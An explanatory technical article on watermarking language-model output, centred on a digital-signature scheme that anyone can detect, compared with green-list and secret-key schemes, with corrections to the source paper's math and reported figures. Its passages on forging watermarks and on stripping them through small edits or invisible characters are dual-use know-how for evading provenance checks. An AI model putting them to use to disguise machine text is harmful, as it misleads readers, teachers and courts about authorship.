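# Publicly detectable watermarking of language model text with digital signatures

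## What is a text watermark, and why is a secret detection key a problem?

A watermark in language model text is a pattern that readers should not notice but a detector can find later. The provider adds it while the model generates the text. The main alternative is to train a classifier on examples of human and machine writing. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* that developers build language models to produce text that resembles human text, so the classifier has fewer differences to detect each time the models improve. The makers of GPTZero, a commercial classifier, advise against reprimanding students based on its results. A watermark does not depend on differences between human and machine writing. The provider adds the pattern deliberately and can therefore calculate how often a false alarm will occur.

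Most watermarking schemes use the same secret key to embed a pattern in text and to detect it. In October 2023, Fairoze and his colleagues first circulated an alternative that hides a digital signature in the text, so that anyone can check for the watermark but only the provider can create it.

### Where the room for a pattern comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. A token k with logit l_k gets probability exp(l_k) divided by the sum of exp(l_i) over all tokens i. Ordinary software outside the neural network draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.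 Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give a different answer each time.

To add a watermark, the server replaces that random draw with a pseudorandom one, using numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Users see normal text, but the key holder can recompute the numbers and notice that the words follow them more closely than they would by chance. Aaronson described this idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022, while he was working on it at OpenAI.

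Watermarking requires the model to have a choice of words. *Meteor*, a 2021 paper by Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues on hiding messages in machine-written text, gives an example that later papers often reuse: "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus". The next word is "Rex". A program can write "Rex" and hide nothing, or write another word and spoil the sentence. A human author would also have written "Rex", so the word is no evidence of who wrote it.

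Entropy measures, in bits, how much choice the model had, and the literature uses three versions of it. Shannon entropy is the average unpredictability of a distribution. Empirical entropy applies to one particular text and is −log₂ of the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. Min-entropy is the cautious version, −log₂ of the probability of the most likely outcome, so with α bits of min-entropy no outcome is more likely than 2^(−α). For example, suppose a model gives the same one-token answer 99 times in 100 and a string of 10,000 random bits the rest of the time. Its Shannon entropy is above 100 bits, but its min-entropy is about 0.015 bits. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, use a model like this to show that high average entropy doesn't guarantee that a given answer can be watermarked, since almost every answer this model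 gives has no room for a watermark.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns any text into a short string of bits that looks random. Anyone can compute it, and the same text always gives the same bits, but changing one letter gives bits with no visible relation to the old ones. A pseudorandom function's output also depends on a secret key, and without the key no efficient test can distinguish that output from truly random numbers.

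A digital signature scheme has three parts. A key generator produces a secret key and a matching public key. A signing algorithm takes the secret key and a message and returns a bit string, the signature. A verification algorithm takes the public key, a message and a signature, and returns true or false. The security requirement, called unforgeability, is that an attacker who has the public key and can obtain signatures on any messages they choose still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. People can therefore be given the means to check signatures without also being able to create them, which isn't possible with the two secret-key watermarks below because the same key is used for both.

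### Green lists

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) make some tokens more likely to be drawn than they otherwise would be. Before each new token, the program combines the tokens just before it (only one in the simplest version) with the key and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a fraction γ of "green" tokens and a remainder of "red" ones. The program adds a bonus δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and draws as usual. The split changes at the next position because the preceding tokens have changed.

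With δ = 2, the bonus multiplies the weight of each green token by e², about 7.4. If the model has many equally good continuations and γ is 0.25, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to about 71%. If "Rex" has a probability of 99% and is red, the model still picks it at least 93% of the time. The bonus therefore mostly affects the output where many tokens are plausible. This protects the quality of predictable passages but leaves almost no watermark signal in them.

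Detection requires neither the model nor the prompt. The detector recomputes the colour of each token from the tokens before it and counts the green ones. In a text of T tokens whose author had no knowledge of the lists, about γT should be green, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1 − γ)T). The test statistic is the distance from that expectation:

z = (green count − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If γ = 0.25 and T = 200, the expected number of green tokens in unmarked text is 50, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. A text with 90 green tokens has z = 40/6.1, or about 6.5, and the chance of unmarked text reaching that count is less than one in a billion. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging text as watermarked when z > 4, which gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. A text of this length meets that threshold with 75 green tokens.

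The failures are what one would expect from the argument about entropy. In one example, the model was continuing a footballer's newspaper interview that it had apparently memorised. The continuation was the same with and without the watermark, and z was −1.13.

Outsiders can also find traces of the biased draw. In a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that when a single preceding token seeds the list, an observer who collects enough output can learn which words the scheme favours after that token. Seeding with more tokens makes this harder, but it also means that each edit disrupts more of the watermark. If five tokens seed each list, altering one token scrambles the colours of the next five.

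Only the "private mode" of this scheme uses a secret key. Its designers meant the basic version to be open, so that a social media platform, for example, could run the detector itself. Anyone can check text for the watermark in the open version, but anyone can also forge it by deliberately choosing green words.

### Seeding the draw from the text itself

Christ and colleagues wanted a watermark that leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Their scheme first encodes each token as a string of bits. For GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, 17 bits per token are enough. The model's distribution over the next token then determines the probability p that each successive bit is 1.

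Suppose for now that the provider and the detector share a secret list of random numbers u₁, u₂, u₃, …, each uniform between 0 and 1. At position j, the program writes a 1 if u_j ≤ p_j and a 0 otherwise. Since u_j is uniform, a 1 appears with probability exactly p_j, just as it would without the watermark. But anyone with the list can see that ones are more common where u_j is small and zeros where it is large. The detector scores each bit as ln(1/u_j) if it is a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u_j)) if it is a 0. The average score is 1 on unrelated text. On watermarked text, the expected score is 1 + ln 2 · H(p_j), where H(p_j) is the Shannon entropy of that bit. This is about 1.69 for a fair coin toss but only 1.008 for a bit that is 99.9% certain, so "Rex" again contributes almost nothing.

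This works for only one response, because reusing the list would make the same prompt return the same answer word for word, and any user who asks twice would notice. Each response needs fresh numbers from its own seed, which the detector must be able to recover from the text alone. Writing the seed openly into the text would make the watermark a visible label.

The solution is to use the start of the text as the seed. The model first generates bits with true randomness, while the program adds up their empirical entropy. When the total reaches the security parameter λ, the bits written so far become the seed r. From then on, the program computes each u_j by applying a pseudorandom function, under the secret key, to r and the position j. The detector has no record of where the seed ends, so it tries every possible end point i. In a text of L bits, it reports a watermark if, for any i, the scores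 of the remaining L − i bits add up to more than (L − i) + λ√(L − i).

Christ and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most L · (4/5)^λ, and that the chance of a new response repeating the seed of one of t − 1 earlier responses is at most (t − 1) · 2^(−λ). If a prompt forces the answer, the entropy never reaches λ and the program does not change the output. Detection requires empirical entropy on the order of λ√L, because the signal must exceed the random noise in a sum of L scores, which grows with √L. So a text four times as long must contain twice as much entropy in total. A variant renews the seed throughout the text, so detection needs only an excerpt with enough entropy.

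### What undetectability adds

The paper's title refers to undetectability, which is defined by a test. A program has access to the ordinary model and to a second system, which is either the ordinary model again or the watermarked version. The program has to determine which one it is, and it may send any prompts it likes, choosing each one based on earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient program without the key answers "watermarked" with the same probability in both cases, up to a negligible difference. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in λ.

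Good quality on a single response is a far weaker property. With the fixed list of random numbers, each response on its own has exactly the right distribution, but comparing two responses reveals the watermark. As Christ and colleagues understand Aaronson's scheme, its guarantee similarly fails once two outputs share a long enough run of text. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) classifies both his scheme and the green lists as detectable in this sense.

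Undetectability is useful in practice because it protects the quality of the text even in uses nobody has thought of. If the watermark made a model measurably worse at translation or at writing code, measuring the drop would detect the watermark, and the proof rules out such tests. Researchers disagree about whether providers need a guarantee this strong. Piet and colleagues (2023) compared secret-key watermarks, preferred the green lists, and judged that requiring no distortion at all was too strict for practice. Fairoze and colleagues reasonably reply that this comparison used a small model, Llama 2 7B, to judge quality and that a better judge might find differences it missed, but this only shows that the question is open.

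Undetectability also limits which outputs a scheme can mark. Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks a noticeable share of outputs with t bits of empirical entropy or less, someone can detect the watermark with a number of queries exponential in t. When t is small, this takes few queries, so better engineering cannot put an undetectable mark on a low-entropy output such as "Rex". More recent work such as *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) also requires the output to contain some entropy.

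### Who should hold the key

Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the company that runs the model marks the model's text with a secret key, and anyone extracting the mark needs the same key. The company has to decide what to do with the key.

If the company keeps the key secret, everyone else must rely on it to test a text. Fairoze and colleagues see two objections. A patient who wonders whether a machine wrote the summary of her medical record would have to give that summary to the company to find out. And when a court wants to know whether a company's model produced some harmful text, only that company can run the test, and it has an interest in the result. Aaronson told Axios, in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), that the simplest way to offer detection would be a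 web page where people paste in a text, but that OpenAI was wary of this from the start because attackers could also use the page. An attacker could keep editing a text until the page no longer detected the watermark. OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's watermark. Google DeepMind deployed a very similar one as part of its SynthID system, but in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson complained that people have to apply to use the detector and that the company grants access sparingly.

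A company could instead publish the key. Christ and colleagues observe that text quality would not suffer, at least for any purpose that does not involve the key. But the watermark would no longer be undetectable, since anyone could run the detector. More seriously, it would lose its protection against forgery. Their guarantee against false alarms covers text written independently of the key, and a forger who has the key can use it to choose his words. With green lists, forgery is almost trivial and does not require a language model. In the 200-token example, the forger needs 75 green tokens. He would get about 50 by chance and could get many of the rest by choosing among synonyms.

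Fairoze and colleagues expect attackers to use this power to discredit the detector by spreading large amounts of human text that carries the mark. The provider could also no longer use the watermark as proof of origin, either to vouch for a text or to deny having produced it. Giving the key only to a few trusted auditors does not avoid the problem, because each auditor could forge the mark, and a leak from any one of them would have the same effect as publishing the key.

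Fairoze and colleagues therefore want a scheme with two keys. The provider generates text with a secret signing key, and anyone can run the detector with a public checking key on their own computer, without the model and without showing the text to anyone else. Text that passes must reuse genuine watermarked output to a stated extent, unless somebody has broken the underlying signature scheme. The patient can keep her record private, and the court doesn't have to take the company's word for the result.

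Because anyone with the public key can detect the watermark, the scheme guarantees only that people without that key cannot tell marked output from ordinary output, a property called distortion-freeness. Since anyone can get the key, this property matters mainly as a guarantee of text quality. The definitions also assume an honest provider that runs the watermarking procedure. In the court example, no arrangement of keys would stop a company from switching the procedure off so that it could deny some of its output. Although a valid signature is strong evidence that a text came from the provider, the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it did not.

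To decide whether text is watermarked, the green-list detector needs only an overall tendency toward green-list tokens. A signature is a specific string, 328 bits long in the implementation by Fairoze and colleagues, and the detector has to recover all of it. They therefore sample continuations from the model repeatedly until the hashes encode the signature.

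## How is a signature written into text and read back?

The provider picks a random string r, called the seed, along with its two keys, and publishes r with the checking key. Fairoze and colleagues use three public hash functions, H₁, H₂ and H₃, and include r in the input to each. H₁ returns a short digest for signing, H₂ returns as many bits as the codeword has, and H₃ returns β bits, where β was 1 or 2 in the experiments.

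### Writing the signature

To write one signed segment, the program goes through these steps:

1. The model writes ℓ tokens in the ordinary way. These tokens are the message block, t.
2. The program computes H₁(r, t) and signs the result with the secret key.
3. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to the signature, which turns it into a longer string, the codeword.
4. The program computes a mask, H₂(r, t), and combines it with the codeword by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.
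5. The model writes ℓ more tokens. The program applies H₃ to r, these tokens, and all the text and bits since the message block. If the hash equals the first β bits of the masked codeword, the tokens stay. If not, the program discards them and the model tries again from the same point.
6. The program repeats step 5 for the next β bits until the text carries the whole masked codeword.

This is the order in the algorithm listing. The caption of the paper's overview diagram swaps H₁ and H₂.

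Suppose a toy code has only two codewords, 0110 and 1001, and β is 1. The signature encodes to 0110 and the mask is 1011. Their XOR is 1101, so the program needs four blocks of text whose hashes are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The model's first attempt at the first block hashes to 0, so the program discards it. The second attempt hashes to 1 and stays in the text. Each attempt has about an even chance of success, so a bit takes two attempts on average and the whole codeword takes about eight.

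Cryptographers used this kind of rejection sampling long before anyone watermarked a language model. Cachin (1998) and Hopper and colleagues (2002) hid secret messages in innocent-looking communication by sampling ordinary messages until one matched the bit they wanted to send.

The signing program doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, since it only draws samples and hashes them. Green lists do require access to the logits. Fairoze and colleagues point out that an outside company could therefore sign text from someone else's model through an ordinary API, although the number of requests would make this expensive. A valid signature thus identifies whoever ran the signing program, who need not be the company that built the model.

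### Reading it back

The detector takes the text, the checking key and r. It treats the first ℓ tokens as a possible message block and hashes the blocks that follow, which gives 1101 in the toy case. It then computes the mask 1011 from the message block and XORs it with 1101 to recover 0110. The decoder turns this into a signature, and the verification algorithm checks the signature against H₁(r, t). If the check fails, the detector moves one position along the text and tries again. The bits recovered from a wrong starting point are effectively random, so they have a negligible chance of forming a valid signature.

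The implementation sets ℓ to 16 or 32 characters. It counts characters rather than tokens because the detector receives text and may not split it into the same tokens that the model produced.

### Why the program masks the codeword and chains the hashes

A codeword has visible structure. In the toy code, the first and last bits always agree, whereas in random strings they agree only half the time. Real codes have subtler patterns of this kind because redundancy makes some bits depend on others. If a code's first bit were always 0, the block after the message block would always come from the half of the possible continuations that hash to 0. Someone who asked the same question often enough would notice that the other half never appeared. The mask hides this structure from anyone who does not know r, and the detector can remove the mask because the message block is in the text.

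In their 2023 preprint, Fairoze and colleagues used no mask, seed or error correction. They embedded the bare signature, then 768 bits long, so they had to choose a signature scheme whose signatures already look random to people without the checking key. The mask removes this requirement.

The preprint already chained the hashes, so each one depends on the earlier blocks. If H₃ used only the current block, an attacker could keep a genuine message block and replace any later block with his own words, as long as the new block had the same hash. With β = 1, about half of all candidate blocks would match. He could do this anywhere in the segment, one passage at a time. With chaining, changing one block alters every later hash, so he must also rewrite everything after it.

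Fairoze and colleagues rightly claim only that chaining makes this attack more difficult. The attacker knows r and can read the required bits from the genuine text. If he has a language model, he can run the same rejection sampling from the first block onward, using about as much computation as the provider did.

### Predictable passages

Rejection sampling works badly where the model has few likely continuations. Suppose one continuation has a probability of 99% and hashes to the wrong bit. About half of the remaining 1% goes to continuations with the right hash, so the program succeeds about once in 200 draws, and it then keeps text that the model would rarely have generated. If only one continuation is possible and its hash is wrong, the program never succeeds. In the preprint, Fairoze and colleagues reported that a single such passage could distort the text or stall generation completely,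 and suggested error correction as a future improvement.

In the revision, after a_max failed draws, the program accepts the block whose hash came closest to the target bits. This leaves a planted error in the codeword, and the decoder can repair up to γ such errors per segment. In the toy case, suppose the third block should hash to 0 but the program accepts one that hashes to 1. The detector reads 1111 and unmasks it to 0100. That differs from 0110 in one place and from 1001 in three, so the decoder chooses 0110.

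In the tests γ was 0 or 2, and correcting two errors lengthened the codeword from 328 to 360 bits. Two errors is a small allowance because a block with only one possible continuation has an even chance of matching a one-bit target, so ten such blocks in a segment would produce five errors on average. Once the algorithm has used up its allowance, it keeps drawing until a block matches, because the loop has no other exit.

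The listing also contains a mistake. When the program computes later hashes, it includes the bits it intended to write, while the detector includes the bits it read. These differ after a planted error, so all later hashes fail to match. For error correction to work, the program has to include the bits it actually wrote.

### Does the text stay the same?

The watermarked text can have the same distribution as ordinary output even though the program discards half or more of what the model writes. The proof compares how an ordinary model and a watermarked one choose the next block. The ordinary model draws from a distribution D. The watermarked model in effect tosses a coin to get a bit b, then draws from D using only the blocks that hash to b.

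If the blocks that hash to 1 have a total probability of exactly ½, watermarked and ordinary sampling give every block the same probability. A block with probability p and hash 1, for example, comes up with probability ½ · p/½ = p. If the total is instead ½ + d, the watermarked model still picks from that group half the time, so the group's probability falls by d. The probability of any event differs between the two procedures by at most |d|.

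The split is close to even when there are many possible blocks and none has much probability. A random hash function in effect assigns each possible block to one side by coin toss, and over many such blocks the tosses average out. With "Rex", one block has nearly all the probability, so the split is close to 100 to 0.

Fairoze and colleagues assume that every block of ℓ tokens has at least α bits of min-entropy. They state that the split then deviates from one half by at least ½ · √α · 2^(−α/2) with probability at most 2 · 2^(−α). They derive this from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random quantities strays far from its average, but they misprint the inequality. Its usual form gives a larger bound, 2e^(−α/2), which still shrinks exponentially as α grows.

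For α = 20, the deviation in this formula is about 0.002, and the corrected bound on the chance of exceeding it is about 1 in 11,000. For α = 4, the deviation is 0.25, so one group could have three quarters of the probability. The corrected bound on the chance of a split at least that uneven is 27%, so the lemma guarantees little in this case.

Small deviations also add up, because a segment has hundreds of blocks. With β = 1 and a 328-bit codeword, a deviation of 0.002 per block allows a total difference of about 0.7 between watermarked and ordinary text. To reduce that total to 0.001, α would have to be about 40.

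The proof also treats the masked bits as random, which is true only while the message blocks differ. If two answers begin with the same message block, they get the same mask and, with the implementation's signature scheme, the same signature. The next block in both answers then comes from the same half of the possible continuations. With α = 20, an observer might see one such repetition in about 1,400 answers to the same prompt. If a chatbot nearly always opens with the same 16 characters, repetitions will happen all the time.

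The guarantee covers only observers without the public key, which here includes r. In a May 2024 draft, Fairoze and colleagues described the text as indistinguishable to anyone without the secret key, which cannot be right for a watermark that the public can detect. They give the correct condition, "without the public detection key", in the version that *IACR Communications in Cryptology* accepted in December 2024.

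### How much entropy do 16 characters have?

The revised paper never measures α, although Fairoze and colleagues write that their evaluation needs to verify that the min-entropy assumption is realistic. The closest evidence is in the 2023 preprint, which reports an average of about 3.5 bits of entropy per token for OPT-1.3B and 3.8 for Llama 2 7B, two small open models from Meta. Many individual tokens had almost none. Fairoze and colleagues expected larger models to have more entropy, but they were extrapolating from these two models.

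English text has roughly four characters per token, so a block of 16 characters would have about 15 bits of entropy on average. Min-entropy is never higher than average entropy and is usually lower. Even if every block had 15 bits of min-entropy, the deviation in the formula would be about 0.011 per block, which adds up to more than 1 over 328 blocks. Two distributions can differ by at most 1, so the bound would rule nothing out.

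At 16 characters, the bound rules nothing out, so the claim that the text is distortion-free has to rest on experiments instead of the proof. The bound doesn't show that the text is distorted either. An observer without r does not know which blocks belong to which half, and may be unable to exploit an uneven split.

In the preprint's measurements, watermarked text from both models had lower entropy than plain text, whereas a distortion-free watermark would leave the average entropy unchanged. Fairoze and colleagues attributed the drop to the program discarding many high-entropy tokens. The revision omits these measurements. The preprint's Llama samples carried four bits in every ten tokens, about as dense as the revision's two bits in 16 characters.

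### The quality test

In their place, the revision reports a test in which Mistral 7B continued passages from news-like web pages and another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 and gave reasons. Fairoze and colleagues compared plain output, plain output generated bit by bit, the secret-key watermark of Christ and colleagues, and their own watermark at several settings, with 250 continuations for each. All the average scores, including those for plain output, fell between 27 and 40, and individual scores varied widely. They reported no statistically significant sign that any method did better than the others.

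They report no significance test, however, and overlapping spreads of individual scores do not show that the methods were equally good, because averages are less uncertain than individual scores. If the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two averages of 250 scores each would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. A gap between two methods close to the full 13 points would be much too large to attribute to chance.

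The low scores also make moderate damage hard to see, because the text was already poor without the watermark. Mistral 7B was a small model even at the time, and it was sampled without any of the usual adjustments that keep unlikely words out. The evaluation does make a drastic loss of quality unlikely at these settings. It cannot establish distortion-freeness, because GPT-4 Turbo graded only the quality of the texts, and distortion-freeness requires that no efficient test can tell watermarked from unwatermarked text, even given many answers.

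### Where the entropy problem stands

Fairoze and colleagues explain that the message block can be made longer where the text is predictable, but the blocks that carry the signature cannot. To adjust a block's length, the program would add up the entropy as the model writes and end the block when the total is high enough, much as Christ and colleagues do for their seed. The detector does not have the model, so it cannot tell where a block ended and would have to try every possible length. It can do this for one message block, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of blocks, and the signature takes hundreds.

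Secret-key watermarks handle predictable text better than the signature scheme does. Earlier secret-key schemes that were undetectable and survived changes to a sizeable fraction of the words needed many high-entropy tokens, with the entropy required of each growing with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* proves that one bit per token is enough, provided that a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch have it. Its watermark survives random substitutions of almost half the tokens. It uses a code that can still be recognised when nearly half of its bits are wrong, so a predictable token only adds one more error. The signature scheme, at its tested setting, can repair two bad blocks in a segment.

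This result is theoretical, and the detector needs the secret key. The entropy requirement remains for watermarks that combine signatures with resistance to editing. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) gives constructions only for "high-entropy language models" that satisfy an explicit entropy condition.

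## How much text does it need, and what does it withstand?

Even text with plenty of entropy must be long enough to hold a signature. Fairoze and colleagues chose BLS signatures, which Boneh, Lynn and Shacham designed in 2001 to be short, but the text still has to carry 328 bits, or 360 with error correction.

### The length of a signed segment

A signed segment is a message block of ℓ characters followed by another ℓ characters for every β bits of the codeword. Its length in characters is therefore

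ℓ + ℓ · (bits / β)

With blocks of ℓ = 16 characters that each carry β = 2 bits, embedding 360 bits takes 180 blocks after the message block. The text therefore needs 16 + 2,880 = 2,896 characters, or about 500 words of English. Blocks of 32 characters double the total to 5,792.

The model has to generate much more than this, because the program discards every block with the wrong hash. A block matches β target bits about once in 2^β attempts, so the model generates about 2^β · (bits/β) · ℓ characters to encode the codeword. The table gives both quantities for the three settings in the experiments, assuming a 360-bit codeword, next to the token counts that Fairoze and colleagues report.

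| ℓ | β | Segment length (characters) | Text drawn (characters) | Reported length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 5,776 | 11,520 | about 1,000 |
| 16 | 2 | 2,896 | 11,520 | about 1,000 |
| 32 | 2 | 5,792 | 23,040 | about 2,000 |

The reported token counts do not fit the segment lengths. Raising β from 1 to 2 should halve the segment length, but the reported count stays the same. At four characters per token, the three segments would have about 1,440, 720 and 1,450 tokens. The reported counts are in the same 1:1:2 ratio as the amounts of text the model draws, but they are far too small to be the totals drawn. Fairoze and colleagues describe the formula for the text drawn as the average number of characters "needed to encode the watermark", so they may have confused the text drawn with the segment length. The segment lengths in characters are reliable because the algorithm fixes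 them, but the token counts are rough at best.

Many chatbot answers are shorter than 500 words. The program starts a segment only if the whole segment will fit, and fills any remaining space with ordinary text, so a short answer has no watermark. In the experiments, Fairoze and colleagues stopped the model from ending its text until the signature was complete. A provider could hardly do that when a user asks a short question.

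For longer texts, the paper suggests saving space by using the last block of one segment as the message block of the next. According to the paper, this takes "significantly fewer tokens", but at the shortest setting it saves only 16 characters out of 2,896.

### Trading length against time and quality

Putting more bits (β) in each block shortens the text but makes a match rarer. The amount of text the model must draw per bit is proportional to 2^β/β, which is 2 for both β = 1 and β = 2, so going from one bit per block to two requires no extra drawing. With 16-character blocks, β = 4 would shorten the segment to 1,456 characters but double the text drawn compared with β = 2. With β = 8, the segment would be 736 characters, but the model would have to draw 16 times as much text as at β = 2.

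Shorter blocks reduce both the length of the text and the amount of sampling, but they leave the model less choice in each block. Because GPT-4 Turbo's quality scores were similar at all settings, Fairoze and colleagues think they could pack the signature more tightly. That test could have missed moderate damage, so it only weakly supports tighter packing. Entropy also sets a minimum length for any encoding, since undistorted text cannot carry more hidden bits than it has entropy. At the 3.5 bits per token measured for OPT-1.3B in the preprint, a 328-bit signature needs at least about 370 characters.

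Fairoze and colleagues measured generation times by running OPT-2.7B on ten prompts, five times each, at six settings. According to the caption of their chart, the times agreed with the formula, so the setting with 32-character blocks was the slowest. The main text gives the opposite order, which is probably a mistake. Allowing two planted errors made the times much less variable on five of the ten prompts, because the program no longer got stuck looking for a matching block.

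They also timed the scheme against their own implementation of the secret-key watermark by Christ and colleagues, this time with Mistral 7B. Generation without a watermark was fastest. The signature scheme took about half as long as the secret-key watermark, which spent most of its time converting the model's vocabulary to bits. Neither program was optimised, and the signature scheme could draw many candidate blocks in parallel.

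The gap in detection times is much larger. The signature detector took about 0.01 seconds, while the secret-key detector took between 10 and 10,000 seconds (almost three hours). But the secret-key detector had to search for the end of the seed, while the signature detector had only one signed segment to check in each test text, at a known starting point.

A signature detector that doesn't know where the watermarked segment starts has to try every starting point. A text of 10,000 characters has about 7,100 possible starting points for a segment of 2,896 characters, so at 0.01 seconds each, the search would take over a minute. Its running time would still scale better than the secret-key detector's, growing linearly with the length of the text rather than quadratically.

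### What survives editing

In a long answer, the program writes segments end to end. If each has length L, the detector is guaranteed to find the watermark as long as 2L consecutive characters survive unchanged. If the surviving stretch begins one character into a segment, its first L − 1 characters belong to an incomplete segment, but the next L form a complete one, which the detector finds.

The watermark survives cropping, or pasting an excerpt into another document, if the remaining text contains one intact segment. At the shortest setting with error correction, any untouched passage of 5,792 characters, or about 1,000 words, is guaranteed to contain one.

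Inside a segment, one changed letter can destroy the watermark. If the letter is in the message block, the detector computes a different digest and a different mask, so the signature fails. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* also notes that changing one bit of the signed block stops verification in signature watermarks of this kind. If the letter is in a later block, the chained hashes change from that block to the end of the segment, and about half of the bits they encode are wrong. An edit near the start of a 360-bit codeword causes about 180 errors, but the code can correct only two. Only edits in the last few blocks have a reasonable chance of doing no harm. Inserting or deleting a character also shifts the boundaries of all later blocks.

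Error correction works for planted errors because the program and the detector hash the same text. After an edit, the detector hashes different text, and chaining spreads the resulting errors to later blocks. Without chaining, changing a letter in one signature block would affect only that block's bits. Chaining therefore makes the watermark more fragile, but it also makes it harder to replace part of a segment.

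Even light copyediting would often remove the watermark. Suppose an editor changes one character in a thousand, at random places. A segment of 2,896 characters has about a 6% chance of remaining unchanged. A document of 20,000 characters has room for six such segments, and the chance that at least one remains unchanged is about 29%. Real edits tend to cluster, which makes the watermark more likely to survive, but someone who wants to remove it needs only one well-placed change per segment.

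Changes that readers can't see can also affect detection. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend normalising text before hashing it, so that extra spaces, invisible characters and lookalike letters from other alphabets make no difference. The published algorithm for the signature scheme has no such step. Adding one would be easy, provided the generator and detector both used it, but it would not protect against changes of wording.

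In an appendix, Fairoze and colleagues propose using an error-correcting code to encode the message and signature together, then embedding the result in the text. The detector would correct errors before checking the recovered message and signature. They write that if the code tolerates 10% errors, the watermark would withstand the replacement of 10% of the words.

That doesn't follow for the block sizes they tested. A block of 16 characters contains about three words, so replacing 10% of the words at random damages about 27% of the blocks. A damaged block's bits are wrong about half the time, which gives an error rate of nearly 14%. The program would also have to give up chaining, or one replaced word would scramble everything after it. Insertions and deletions need a different kind of code, and Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that the known ones are less efficient. They did not implement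 the proposal.

### What a valid signature proves

The unforgeability guarantee covers an attacker who has the public key and can collect as many watermarked texts as he likes. He wins if he produces a text that passes detection and shares no stretch of ℓ characters with any text he collected. Fairoze and colleagues prove that his chance of winning is negligible.

They show that anyone who could win this game could also forge ordinary digital signatures. If an attacker wins, the detector must have found a message block with a valid signature in his text. That block has ℓ characters and appears in none of the genuine texts, so the provider never signed it. Unless two different blocks happen to have the same digest, the attacker has produced a valid signature on a new message, which the signature scheme is assumed to make infeasible. So an honest writer's text will practically never pass by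 accident, and the proof doesn't depend on how predictable the text is.

The guarantee against forgery is limited because the provider signs only the message block, not the text that carries the signature. At the shortest setting, the signature covers 16 of the segment's 2,896 characters, or about half a percent. Fairoze and colleagues write that a forgery must contain "an overwhelming portion of tokens" from genuine watermarked text, but their theorem requires an overlap of only ℓ characters. At the shortest setting, ℓ is 16 characters, or about three words, and two unrelated English texts can easily share that much.

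A longer message block would let the signature cover more text, and Fairoze and colleagues note that the required overlap is adjustable. But a longer block also makes the segment longer, and the text that carries the signature would still be unsigned. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* describes the same gap in its own basic design, where each block carries the signature of the previous block, so when two blocks pass the check, the signature authenticates only the first.

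In a dispute over a harmful passage, a positive result proves that the provider signed a particular short string, but not that the model wrote the rest of the segment or document. A detector intended for use in court should at least show which characters the signature covers.

### Comparison with the secret-key watermarks

The signature scheme is best at controlling who can check for the watermark and who can forge it. The secret-key schemes tolerate edits better, and green lists also work on much shorter texts.

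| | Green lists | Undetectable secret-key watermark | Signature watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check | Key holders, or anyone in the open version | Key holders | Anyone |
| Who can forge | Anyone who can check | Key holders | Only the provider, unless the text reuses genuine output |
| Effect on output | Favours green tokens | None that a test without the key can find | None that a test without the public key can find, if every block has enough entropy |
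| Minimum length | Tens of tokens in favourable text | Depends on entropy and threshold | About 2,900 characters at the shortest setting |
| Edits survived | Changes to roughly a fifth of the tokens in long, strongly marked text | Cropping, and some substitutions after the seed | Cropping that leaves a whole segment; almost no edits inside one |
| Evidence | Grows with length | Grows with length | All or nothing |

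In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, the average z-score passed 5 after only 35 tokens when the model used beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. When the model used ordinary random sampling, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, their detector caught 98.4% of watermarked texts of about 200 tokens at a threshold of z = 4.

They also calculated how much editing a green-list watermark can withstand, using a strict version in which half the vocabulary is green and the model never picks a red token. Changing a token can make it red, and can also make the next token red because it changes the list for that position. So 200 changes to a text of 1,000 tokens create at most 400 red tokens, and the remaining 600 green tokens give z = 2 · (600 − 500)/√1000, or about 6.3. An attacker who knows the lists needs about 220 changes to bring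 z below 4. One who doesn't know them creates only one red token per change on average, so z is still about 19 after 200 changes. A signed text of the same length would contain one segment at the shortest setting, and changing a single word could erase its watermark.

The softer version of green lists that a provider would use in practice starts with fewer green tokens, so it can lose fewer before detection fails. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested it by having another language model, T5-Large, replace words in 500 watermarked texts. They measured the damage by AUC, the probability that a random watermarked text looks more watermarked than a random human one. Replacing 10% of the tokens lowered AUC by only 0.01. Replacing 30% weakened the watermark much more, but it also tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds the wording.

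The watermark by Christ and colleagues falls between the two. Changing any part of the seed changes all the random numbers that follow, but replacing a token after the seed affects only that token's score. Inserting or deleting a token misaligns every later token with the random numbers. The variant that keeps renewing the seed limits this damage.

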